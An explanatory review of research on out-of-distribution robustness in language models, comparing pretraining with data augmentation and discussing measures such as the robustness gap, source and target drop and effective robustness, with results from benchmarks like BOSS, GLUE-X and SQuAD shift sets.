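# Pretraining versus augmentation as sources of out-of-distribution robustness in language models

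## What do distribution shift, pretraining and augmentation mean, and how is robustness measured?

Language models and speech recognisers learn from one body of data and then work on another. A distribution shift is a difference between the two, such as a new topic, a different style of writing, an unfamiliar accent or a later year. Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well despite such a shift. Two common ways to improve it are pretraining, which trains a model on a large, general dataset before training it for a particular task, and augmentation, which adds altered or newly generated examples to the task's training set.

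Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones on IMDb, a collection of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They then tested the classifiers on SST-2, which consists of short reviews by experts. The task was the same, but the style of the reviews was different. One classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. It labelled 89.9% of unseen IMDb reviews correctly but only 63.7% of the SST-2 reviews, where random guessing would get about half right. Pretrained Transformers, the family that includes current language models, lost much less accuracy on the same pair of datasets.

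### Training, adaptation and augmentation

During pretraining, a language model typically learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning then updates the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, on labelled examples of one task. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They describe how this two-stage process led researchers to shift from asking how well one task helps another to asking how well general knowledge of language adapts to a task. Some developers add continued pretraining between the two stages, in which the model trains on more unlabelled text from the target domain or task. Speech recognisers can also learn at scale from weak supervision, meaning abundant labels of uneven quality, such as transcripts found on the web.

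Models that are not called pretrained can still have pretrained parts. The LSTM above took its word vectors from word2vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from a large corpus, but the part of the network that combines words into sentences was not pretrained.

A large pretrained model can also perform a task without changes to its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the task, such as a passage and a question about it. In-context learning adds a few worked examples to the prompt. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) treat zero-shot use, in-context learning and fine-tuning as ways of adapting a model to a task, which lets them plot very different systems on one chart.

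Test data are "in-distribution" when they come from the same source as the task's training data. This definition is harder to apply to a prompted model than to a fine-tuned one, which has a definite training set. For in-context learning, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a shift as a case where the worked examples in the prompt come from one domain and the test item from another. A zero-shot model has no task examples, so researchers have to choose a reference dataset by convention.

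Whether a text is out-of-distribution also depends on the pretraining data. A film review can be out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data but familiar from the pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for heavily pretrained models, so it trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no misspellings, and then introduces misspellings. Nobody can do this with a commercial model, where test items or close variants of them may appear in the pretraining data. This test overlap can make memory look like robustness.

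Augmentation changes or adds to the labelled examples. A developer might replace words with synonyms, translate a sentence into another language and back, add background noise to a recording, or ask a language model to write new examples. An altered copy usually keeps the original's label, but that label may no longer be correct. For example, deleting "not" can turn a bad review into a good one. Augmentation and pretraining intervene at different points, so a developer can use both, and the practical question is often how much augmentation still helps a pretrained model.

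### Kinds of shift

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition. The term broadly refers to a collection of texts that share topics or style, and domains can be divided by genre, such as telephone calls, fiction or government documents. A shift in time occurs when the training text comes from one period and the test text from another. All of these shifts arise in ordinary use, without anyone trying to make the model fail.

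A little notation separates two things that such shifts can do. Write x for the input and y for the correct label. The data distribution then factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The reviews look different, for example, but any given review should still get the same label. The move from IMDb to SST-2 appears to be mostly of this kind. In label shift, p(y | x) itself changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a review of software and positive in a review of mascara. No model can label the phrase correctly in both settings from those three words alone. If the input also names the product, the conflict disappears and only a covariate shift remains, which a model can reasonably be expected to handle. p(y | x) can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a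 survey, mentions words that once signalled a negative opinion and later became slang for something good.

Another problem is spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the training examples often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence, so words like "no" and "never" came to predict "contradiction". A model can rely on these words without comparing the sentences and still score well on an in-distribution test, because the test items share the pattern. The failure appears only on examples that break the pattern. One of the more targeted uses of augmentation is to add such counterexamples to the training data, for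 instance a pair whose second sentence contains "never" but does follow from the first.

In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for small edits that make a particular model err but would not change a human reader's answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, list swapped letters ("plcae" for "place"), substituted words and paraphrases among the usual methods. Text from a new newspaper or a later year, by contrast, is not chosen to expose a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their tests, arguing that such examples often have little to do with real-world performance.

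These kinds of shift can overlap. A change of domain can also break a spurious correlation, since the new writers may lack the old writers' habits. The distinctions are still useful because methods that help with one kind of shift do not reliably help with another. Li and colleagues point to methods that improve results on one kind of shifted data and sometimes worsen them on another. A claim that a model is "more robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of shift.

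### The robustness gap, and the trouble with it

The simplest measure is the robustness gap, the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. For the LSTM it is 89.9 − 63.7, or about 26 points. Speech researchers usually report word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. Lower error rates are better, so the gap is then the out-of-distribution rate minus the in-distribution rate.

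The gap is popular because measuring it takes only one model and two test sets. But it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model failing to carry over what it learned and how much comes from the second test set being harder. If the second set is harder, even a model trained for it would do badly.

Calderon and colleagues pull these apart with a pair of measures. Call the training domain the source and the new domain the target, and write s(A→B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. Then

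source drop = s(source→source) − s(source→target)

target drop = s(target→target) − s(source→target).

The source drop is the robustness gap of a source-trained model under another name. The target drop keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. Subtracting one line from the other gives

source drop = target drop + [s(source→source) − s(target→target)],

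where the bracket measures how much lower models score on the target even when each has trained at home.

News articles show how much the choice can matter. Hendrycks and colleagues split ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset with automatically generated questions, into articles from CNN and articles from the Daily Mail. They trained DocQA, a question-answering model built on word vectors, on each half. These are the percentages of questions it answered exactly right:

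| Trained on | Tested on CNN | Tested on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| Daily Mail | 36.9 | 30.8 |

The CNN-trained model scores 39.0 on CNN and 29.7 on the Daily Mail, a source drop of 9.3 points, or nearly a quarter of its score. The target drop is only 1.1 points, because a model trained on the Daily Mail itself scores just 30.8 there. The other 8.2 points reflect a harder test, so the source drop alone makes the CNN-trained model look more fragile than it is.

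In the other direction, the Daily Mail model scores 30.8 in-distribution and 36.9 out-of-distribution. Its source drop is therefore −6.1, so it appears to benefit from distribution shift. But its target drop is 39.0 − 36.9 = 2.1, slightly worse than that of the other model, which had seemed more fragile. Averaged over the two directions, both measures come to the same 1.6 points because the difficulty term changes sign and cancels.

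Calderon and colleagues checked how typical this is across seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts. For fine-tuned models, the difference between the two in-domain scores accounted for 83% of the variance in source drop on natural language inference, 75% on question answering, 34% on sentiment analysis, and 27% on a finer-grained version of sentiment analysis that judges opinions about particular aspects of a product. Domain shift does hurt performance badly in some tasks, but the source drop alone isn't enough to identify them. They also found that a positive target drop often occurs without a source drop, as with the Daily Mail model. A developer who measured only the source drop would miss the problem in such cases.

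However, measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the target, which developers often lack. Those data must also match the source data in quantity and quality, or s(target→target) will be too low and make the source-trained model look more robust than it is. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make the same case for holding the test set fixed in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten real-world shifts, but report that they could not train purely on target data for any of their datasets. Where they could, they trained a comparison model on a mixture of source and target data.

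Human scores can serve as a control for question difficulty instead. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) presents new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The new sets use passages from the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. On these, models' scores fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points of F1, a measure of word overlap between the given and the correct answer. The researchers took the tests too, and their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. This suggests that harder questions explain only a small part of the models' losses, provided that what is hard for people is about equally hard for models, which is far from guaranteed.

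*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies the logic of the target drop to newer models. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three openly available language models on real user prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the tested period, group or region. With another language model as judge, the shifted models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons on average. Two equally good models would each lose at most half, so the choice of fine-tuning data still mattered despite extensive pretraining. The loss rate measures how often the oracle gave the better answer, not how much better it was, so the figure does not mean that quality fell by 73%.

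### Effective robustness

Neither drop accounts for another confounder, the tendency of better models to score higher everywhere. If augmentation raises both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution score, the model may be more robust or just better overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness, which compares a model's out-of-distribution score with the one predicted from its in-distribution score.

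The procedure begins with a set of baseline models. Researchers plot each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy and fit a straight line. They first put both accuracies through the logit function,

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely dents it, and logit axes give the former step the greater length. The choice is mainly empirical: *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that straight lines fit image-classification results better on these axes than on plain ones, especially when accuracies span a wide range. With fitted slope w and intercept b, a model's effective robustness is

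acc(out) − expit(w · logit(acc(in)) + b),

where expit is the inverse of logit and turns the prediction back into an ordinary accuracy.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the fitted trend be

logit(out) = 0.9 · logit(in) − 0.8.

A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a logit of ln 9, or 2.197. Its predicted out-of-distribution logit on the trend is 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.8 = 1.178, which corresponds to an accuracy of expit(1.178), or 76.4%. If the model reaches 82% out-of-distribution, its effective robustness is 82 − 76.4 = 5.6 percentage points.

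A weakness of the robustness gap is that it can shrink through higher in-distribution accuracy alone. Models exactly on the same made-up line have no effective robustness, yet their gap falls from 20.9 points at 70% in-distribution accuracy to 13.6 at 90% and 8.6 at 95%. A model that scores 95% in-distribution and 84% out-of-distribution beats the earlier model's 82% on the shifted test, but is 2.4 points below the 86.4% the line predicts for it.

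Someone choosing a model to deploy might reasonably prefer the one that scores 84%. Effective robustness helps explain scores but is a poor way to rank models, because a method can raise it while lowering both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also use a cruder measure, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy when a method is applied to the same model, and want both measures to increase.

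Awadalla and colleagues fit their baseline to fully fine-tuned question-answering models, nearly all of which start from pretrained Transformers. Such models score around zero by construction. Their scores are not evidence against pretraining, because the baseline already includes its benefit. The comparison can still show whether another way of adapting a pretrained model does better than ordinary fine-tuning.

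A more awkward problem arises when models have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on two datasets and found that whichever group had *not* trained on the in-distribution data looked more robust. The reason is mechanical. An unfamiliar reference test lowers a model's in-distribution score, which lowers the prediction, which makes the same out-of-distribution score look impressive. Their remedy is to use a reference test for each training source and fit a plane,

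logit(out) = w₁ · logit(in₁) + w₂ · logit(in₂) + b.

In one of their comparisons, this cut an apparent advantage from 3.9 points to 0.6. The advantage of zero-shot language models may also be overstated when researchers plot them against SQuAD, on which they have had no task training. The remedy is harder to apply to these models because it requires a test set that matches the pretraining data, and a corpus drawn from much of the web has no obvious one.

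## How much less do pretrained models lose when the domain or genre changes?

The film-review and news results above come from a larger comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested thirteen models on seven datasets. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six more started from word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) and combined them by averaging, with an LSTM, or with a ConvNet, a network that picks out informative short runs of words. DocQA handled reading comprehension. The other five were pretrained Transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large and their relatives RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT Large but learned from more text.

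The test sets had to differ from the training data without changing the task. For film reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues paired two existing datasets, IMDb and SST-2. They split the other five by where each text came from:

- Yelp restaurant reviews, by cuisine (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese)
- Amazon reviews, by product (five kinds of clothing, music and films)
- STS-B, a set of sentence pairs to rate for similarity of meaning, by source (Images and MSRvid, both captions; Headlines and MSRpar, both news)
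- ReCoRD, by newspaper
- MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, by genre (telephone calls, face-to-face conversations or letters)

The captions produced one of the starkest contrasts. STS-B scores are the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. After training on Images, the word2vec LSTM scored 75.7 on Images and 38.3 on MSRvid, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 on Images and 94.3 on MSRvid.

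On film reviews, the size of pretrained models' advantage depends heavily on which older model they are compared with. The word2vec LSTM fell 26 points from IMDb to SST-2, the largest drop of the ten models in that test. The word2vec ConvNet fell from 91.0% to 83.0%, BERT Base from 91.8% to 87.6%, and RoBERTa from 94.3% to 91.0%. BERT Base therefore lost about 22 points less than the LSTM but only about 4 points less than the ConvNet.

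Changing genre in MNLI made almost no difference. BERT Base trained on telephone calls scored 81.4% on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. But the published MNLI scores cover only pretrained models, so we can't tell from them whether older models would have lost more. The Amazon scores cover only BERT Base, which did well when moved between kinds of clothing but badly when moved from baby clothing to music.

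### What remains after allowing for test difficulty

For most pairs of datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models in both directions. As with CNN and the Daily Mail above, averaging the two robustness gaps removes the effect of test difficulty. These are the average losses, in points:

| Datasets | word2vec LSTM | word2vec ConvNet | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and MSRvid | 39 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
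| Headlines and MSRpar | 52 | 42 | 11 | 9 |
| IMDb and SST-2 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Yelp, all pairs of cuisines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows use correlations and the last two use accuracy, so losses can be compared only within a row. The pretrained models lost far less on sentence similarity and somewhat less on film reviews, although IMDb and SST-2 may be too alike to be a hard test. On Yelp they had no advantage, because the LSTMs and ConvNets also lost almost nothing.

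Pretraining didn't prevent large losses everywhere. BERT Base fell 17.1 points, from 87.0 to 69.9, when the test data changed from Headlines to MSRpar. About half of that drop reflects a harder test, since BERT Base scored only 78.8 on MSRpar even after training on it. The word2vec LSTM scored −1.9 after the same change, so its ratings had essentially no relation to the human ones.

On ReCoRD, BERT Large answered 67.2% of questions exactly right when trained and tested on CNN articles, far more than DocQA, but it was no more robust. When the models were trained on CNN articles and tested on Daily Mail articles, or the reverse, BERT Large's average loss was about the same as DocQA's. Only RoBERTa had no average loss.

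The results also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the Transformer architecture, because every Transformer in the study was pretrained, while the older networks had only pretrained word vectors. Separating the two would require a comparison with a BERT that hadn't been pretrained.

### Model size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger BERT and ALBERT models didn't tend to have smaller robustness gaps, unlike larger image classifiers. BERT Base and BERT Large both lost about 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2, and BERT Large lost more from Headlines to MSRpar (24.7 points against 17.1). BERT Large still scored higher on SST-2 (88.6% against 87.6%), so someone who only cares about accuracy on the new domain might prefer it.

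They also concluded that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. DistilBERT, the distilled version of BERT, lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But in the other direction DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT Base gained 3.6, so their average changes are nearly identical. The MNLI results support the conclusion better, since DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on letters while BERT Base gained 0.9.

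The evidence that pretraining data matters comes mostly from RoBERTa, which usually lost less than BERT Large. Hendrycks and colleagues point to RoBERTa's larger and more diverse pretraining data. That is plausible, but RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe's vectors were trained on far more text than BERT, yet models using them generally lost more.

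*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark, broadly supports this picture. It keeps the training sets of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and adds fifteen test sets from other sources. On average, DistilBERT lost 22.8% of its in-distribution score, BERT Base 21.9%, BERT Large 21.0%, RoBERTa Base 19.4% and RoBERTa Large 18.5%, while human annotators lost 7.8%. Distillation and size each made a difference of about one percentage point. RoBERTa Base lost less than BERT Large with little more than a third as many weights, so how a model was pretrained seems to have mattered more than its size.

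### Recognising unfamiliar text

A model that can't handle an unfamiliar text might at least flag it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on SST-2 and then giving them text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. Each input x received the anomaly score

−max p(y | x),

where the maximum runs over the possible labels y. The less confident the classifier is in its best guess, the higher the score. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts and counted how many ordinary SST-2 reviews it flagged by mistake. Random flagging would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

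The word2vec LSTM did hardly better than that, averaging 92%. The ConvNets had rates of 63% to 67%, BERT Base 33% and BERT Large 31%. RoBERTa, the strongest model in most of the other tests, had a rate of 43%, so the two kinds of robustness don't always go together. Even BERT Large would flag nearly a third of ordinary reviews, which is too many for most uses.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* found that question-answering models were overconfident on unfamiliar domains, so letting them decline to answer whenever their confidence was low worked badly. Training a second model to predict the first one's errors worked better. This task differs from spotting newsgroup posts among film reviews because the model can answer many of the unfamiliar questions.

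### Question answering when only the source of the passages changes

Datasets from different teams can differ in how people labelled them as well as in their text. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure, with the same interface, instructions and time per task for the crowdworkers, and changing only the source of the passages. As a control, they first collected new questions on fresh Wikipedia articles. Scores on this control set differed from the original ones by only 1.5 F1 points on average across more than 100 models. The new collection process therefore explains little of the much larger losses on Reddit and Amazon passages.

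For the human baseline, the researchers practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. These are some of the F1 scores:

| | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

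BERT Large, a pretrained Transformer, lost 11.9 points when tested on Amazon reviews instead of SQuAD, much less than the 21.0 points lost by BiDAF, an older network built on word vectors. Both lost much more than humans, whose scores fell only slightly. XLNet, another pretrained Transformer, matched humans on SQuAD but scored more than 10 points below them on Amazon reviews.

ELMo is a pretrained language model made of LSTMs. On Reddit, a version of BiDAF with self-attention lost 15.2 points without ELMo and 13.3 with it. This suggests that pretraining can help without a Transformer, though the difference is small and comes from a single pair of models.

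BERT's SQuAD score predicts much of its smaller loss. Across all the models, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. BERT Large scored 15.5 points higher than BiDAF on SQuAD, so the trend predicts a lead of 15.5 × 1.36, or about 21 points, on Amazon, and the actual lead was 24.6. But the trend itself includes pretrained models, so pretraining may have contributed more than the remaining 3.5 points.

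Extra labelled data also helped sometimes. Delphi, a system trained on six question-answering datasets, scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 87.7 on Amazon, the best Amazon score of any model. Many other systems trained on the same additional datasets gained little or no robustness.

When Awadalla and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 350 models and fifteen shifted datasets, fine-tuned models again followed a common trend, whatever their architecture. Zero-shot use and in-context learning lifted models above that trend, but two fine-tuning methods designed to improve robustness did not. The best in-context model roughly matched the best fine-tuned model on the shifted datasets despite scoring over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Some of that advantage may come from using SQuAD as the reference test, but the result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness a model gains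 in pretraining.

### A contrary result from mislabelled training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested ten of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had used and concluded that the pretrained ones were less robust to noisy data than several older ones. They made the data noisy by flipping between 30% and 90% of the positive and negative labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training sets, and left the evaluation labels unchanged. In their main comparison, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the best Transformer score from 94.3% to 80.4%, but the best LSTM score only from 86.3% to 82.9%.

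The training and test reviews came from the same source, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on domain shift. A model could adapt well to a new genre and still be easily misled by bad labels. There are also reasons to doubt the ranking.

One is the metric, which divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy at noise levels up to 50%, so a flat curve scores well even if accuracy is low. In an appendix table of maximum accuracies, a model that averages word2vec vectors went from 80.8% to 80.5% when 30% of the labels were flipped, for a ratio of about 130. RoBERTa went from 94.9% to 88.7%, for a ratio of about 5, but it was still 8 points more accurate, and no older model beat it at that noise level. When half of the labels in a two-way task are wrong, they carry no information and every model drops to about 50%, so the models that started with the highest accuracy lose the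 most.

RoBERTa's results also look unstable. Flipping 70% of the labels is equivalent to flipping 30% and swapping the names of the two labels. BERT Large had similar maximum accuracies in the two cases, 89.4% and 88.0%, but RoBERTa scored 88.7% with 30% flipped and only 50.9% with 70% flipped, probably because a training run failed.

When many labels are wrong, accuracy depends heavily on how long training lasts, because a model tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the errors later. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) flipped 40% of the IMDb labels. BERT Base scored 65.1% when they let training finish, but 85.9% when they stopped at peak accuracy on held-out data with equally noisy labels. With clean labels it scored 94.0%. Mishra and colleagues got at most 80.4% from BERT Base with fewer flipped labels, so their training set-up may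 account for part of the drop in accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining helps with random label errors. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) found in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* that 30% label noise reduced BERT's performance at finding names in text by only 0.9% if training stopped before memorisation began. A BERT with random starting weights lacked this robustness, which suggests that it came from pretraining rather than the architecture. Tänzer and colleagues also identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90% by grouping examples according to their training loss. Mishra and colleagues had tried and failed to filter out flipped labels using simple classifiers built on RoBERTa's representations.

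Real labelling errors do more harm than random flips. Zhu and colleagues also trained BERT on Hausa news headlines labelled by keyword rules, such as assigning the topic "Africa" to headlines that mention an African country. About half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.0%. Such errors follow patterns in the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task. The study tested no older networks, so it does not show whether an LSTM would do better. *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark of labelling errors in the same name-finding task, likewise found that models memorised real errors immediately and simulated ones only later. Real errors therefore leave less time to stop training before the model memorises them.

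## Does the advantage hold on harder tests and in larger models?

Some tests on which pretrained models look robust are easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets used to study robustness. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on these pairs. On 14 pairs whose test data came from a new source, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and no more than 3% lower on the new data, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. A small model was enough in most of these cases.

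Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built the BOSS benchmark to avoid this problem. They objected that Yang and colleagues had chosen the test sets for their GLUE-X benchmark mainly for popularity. BOSS covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, finding names in text, and question answering. Each task has one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets.

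Their code page, *ood nlp* (2023), describes how they chose the datasets. They picked each training dataset by its source and size, so that a model could learn the task from it. They then used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar the candidate datasets were in meaning, looking for test sets that were unlike one another. They trained models on the training dataset, tested them on the remaining candidates and kept the datasets that proved difficult.

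The last step made a large difference in sentiment analysis. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, T5-large, a pretrained Transformer with about 740 million parameters, scored 90.94% on Amazon reviews, 92.69% on IMDb and 47.38% on DynaSent. Each DynaSent sentence is positive, negative or neutral, so random guessing would get about a third right. BOSS includes DynaSent and leaves out IMDb. A benchmark that relied on IMDb would have shown no robustness gap for this model.

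BOSS chooses tests for their low scores, which guarantees large gaps, and some of each gap will come from harder or more ambiguous text. Calderon and colleagues count BOSS among the "challenge sets", which they think exaggerate how fragile models are. In their own collection of ordinary domain shifts, the large fine-tuned models lost an average of 2 to 3 points on sentiment analysis, 1.5 on natural language inference and less than half a point on question answering, where the shift was mild because every domain was a topic within Wikipedia. Average losses were much larger, at 22 to 24 points, when models judged opinions about particular aspects of a product. BOSS is therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how much performance a typical deployment would lose.

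### When a better in-distribution score helps

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of pretrained models, varying the model size, the number of training steps, the number of examples and the share of trainable weights. Their plots of out-of-distribution against in-distribution scores had three typical shapes.

In the simplest pattern, in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores rise together along a straight line. In another, out-of-distribution scores rise slowly up to a bend in the line, after which a small in-distribution gain brings a large out-of-distribution one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that early in training, models learn spurious correlations that help only on familiar data, and that they learn more of the actual task later.

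The remaining shape is a V, which appeared mainly in natural language inference. As the in-distribution score improves, the out-of-distribution score first falls and then recovers. The proposed explanation is a "distractor task", such as checking how many words the two sentences share. A mid-sized model may be better than a small one at this shortcut, so it does worse where the shortcut fails. A more capable model can compare the sentences' meanings instead.

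One pair of datasets fitted none of these patterns. Models that did better on Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, did steadily worse on AdvCivil, an adversarial version. Learning the training data more thoroughly seems to have made these models rely more on cues that the adversarial edits removed.

These shapes complicate the use of effective robustness, which compares each model with a straight trend line. If the true relation is V-shaped, a straight line will pass below the models at both ends and above those in the middle, so the weakest and strongest models will appear to have extra robustness because of the curve's shape.

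### Methods designed to add robustness

BOSS also tested five ways of making fine-tuned models more robust. EDA augments the training data by randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words. FreeLB makes small adversarial changes to the word vectors during training. Label smoothing discourages fully confident predictions, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly. The fifth method trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, so that it is less likely to learn the same shortcuts.

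Ordinary fine-tuning was hard to beat. In the preprint's sentiment analysis results, EDA raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.9% to 91.7% but lowered it on DynaSent from 47.4% to 46.4%. It lowered accuracy much more in natural language inference, from 89.4% to 65.6% on MNLI and from 63.3% to 46.4% on WANLI, one of the out-of-distribution sets. Random word edits can easily change whether one sentence follows from another, though a drop this large might also reflect a failed training run.

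EDA appeared to raise accuracy on ContractNLI, a set of legal texts, from 37.1% to 46.3%. But T0-3B and T5-3B, which were not fine-tuned on the task, both scored 46.29%. The identical scores suggest that these two models gave nearly every item the same label, and the EDA model may have done so too.

FreeLB was the most successful of the five methods and improved results on more than half of the datasets, usually slightly. It raised the score on NewsQA by 1.3 points but lowered it by 2.4 on CoNLL, a test of finding names. Training alongside a biased model lowered scores on every dataset but one. FreeLB was also one of the two methods that did not lift models above the trend in the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues.

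### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

A bigger change came from not fine-tuning at all. Yuan and colleagues compared their small fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, a much larger OpenAI model from 2022, which they gave a few worked examples from the training dataset. Here are some of the scores:

| Task | Test data | Small fine-tuned model | Prompted text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
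| Sentiment | Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Inference | MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 50.9 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD (in-distribution) | 79.9 | 48.6 |
| | CoNLL | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (in-distribution) | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 54.8 |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 69.6 |

The preprint gives two different baselines for toxicity detection. On the other four tasks, the fine-tuned models scored higher on every in-distribution set, while the prompted model scored higher on seven of the twelve out-of-distribution sets. It scored lower on all three sets for finding names, which requires marking exact spans of text. Taking the worked examples from the same source as the test items generally didn't help, except in question answering. Yuan and colleagues caution that the larger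 models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

Calderon and colleagues found the same trade-off with newer prompted models. They compared the best fine-tuned model for each task with GPT-4, which received four worked examples. These are average scores when the examples or training data came from the same domain as the test, and when they came from a different one:

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
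|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Opinions about aspects | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

On opinions about aspects, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points in a new domain and GPT-4 lost 3, but their scores there were less than a point apart. GPT-4 looks far more robust mainly because it scored much lower in the original domain. A small drop is also weaker evidence of robustness for a prompted model. Changing the domain means replacing four examples in the prompt, so a model that ignored its examples would show no drop, however badly it did the task.

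These results favour fine-tuning for a system that will process only one kind of text. For unfamiliar text, the better method depends on the task, so a developer would have to test both.

Awadalla and colleagues studied the range between these two extremes by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, two models that generate text, on increasing numbers of SQuAD examples. Effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. With few examples, models that learned to write out the answer kept more effective robustness than models with an added layer for marking the answer in the passage. Writing the answer is closer to what such models do in pretraining, which may explain why they kept more of what they had learned. Updating only a small share of the weights made no noticeable difference.

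Effective robustness can fall even when accuracy on new text rises. Calderon and colleagues found that adding examples to the training set or the prompt usually improved scores both within and across domains, but sometimes improved the score in the familiar domain more, which widened the gap. They describe this as stronger "anchoring" to the source domain. A developer who wants the best score on new text shouldn't discard labelled data just to narrow the gap.

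### The effect of model size

Awadalla and colleagues found little relation between model size and effective robustness. They checked this within two families, BERT and GPT-2, to hold the architecture and pretraining data constant. They also found that architecture made no difference, but this is less certain because the types of Transformer they compared were pretrained on different data.

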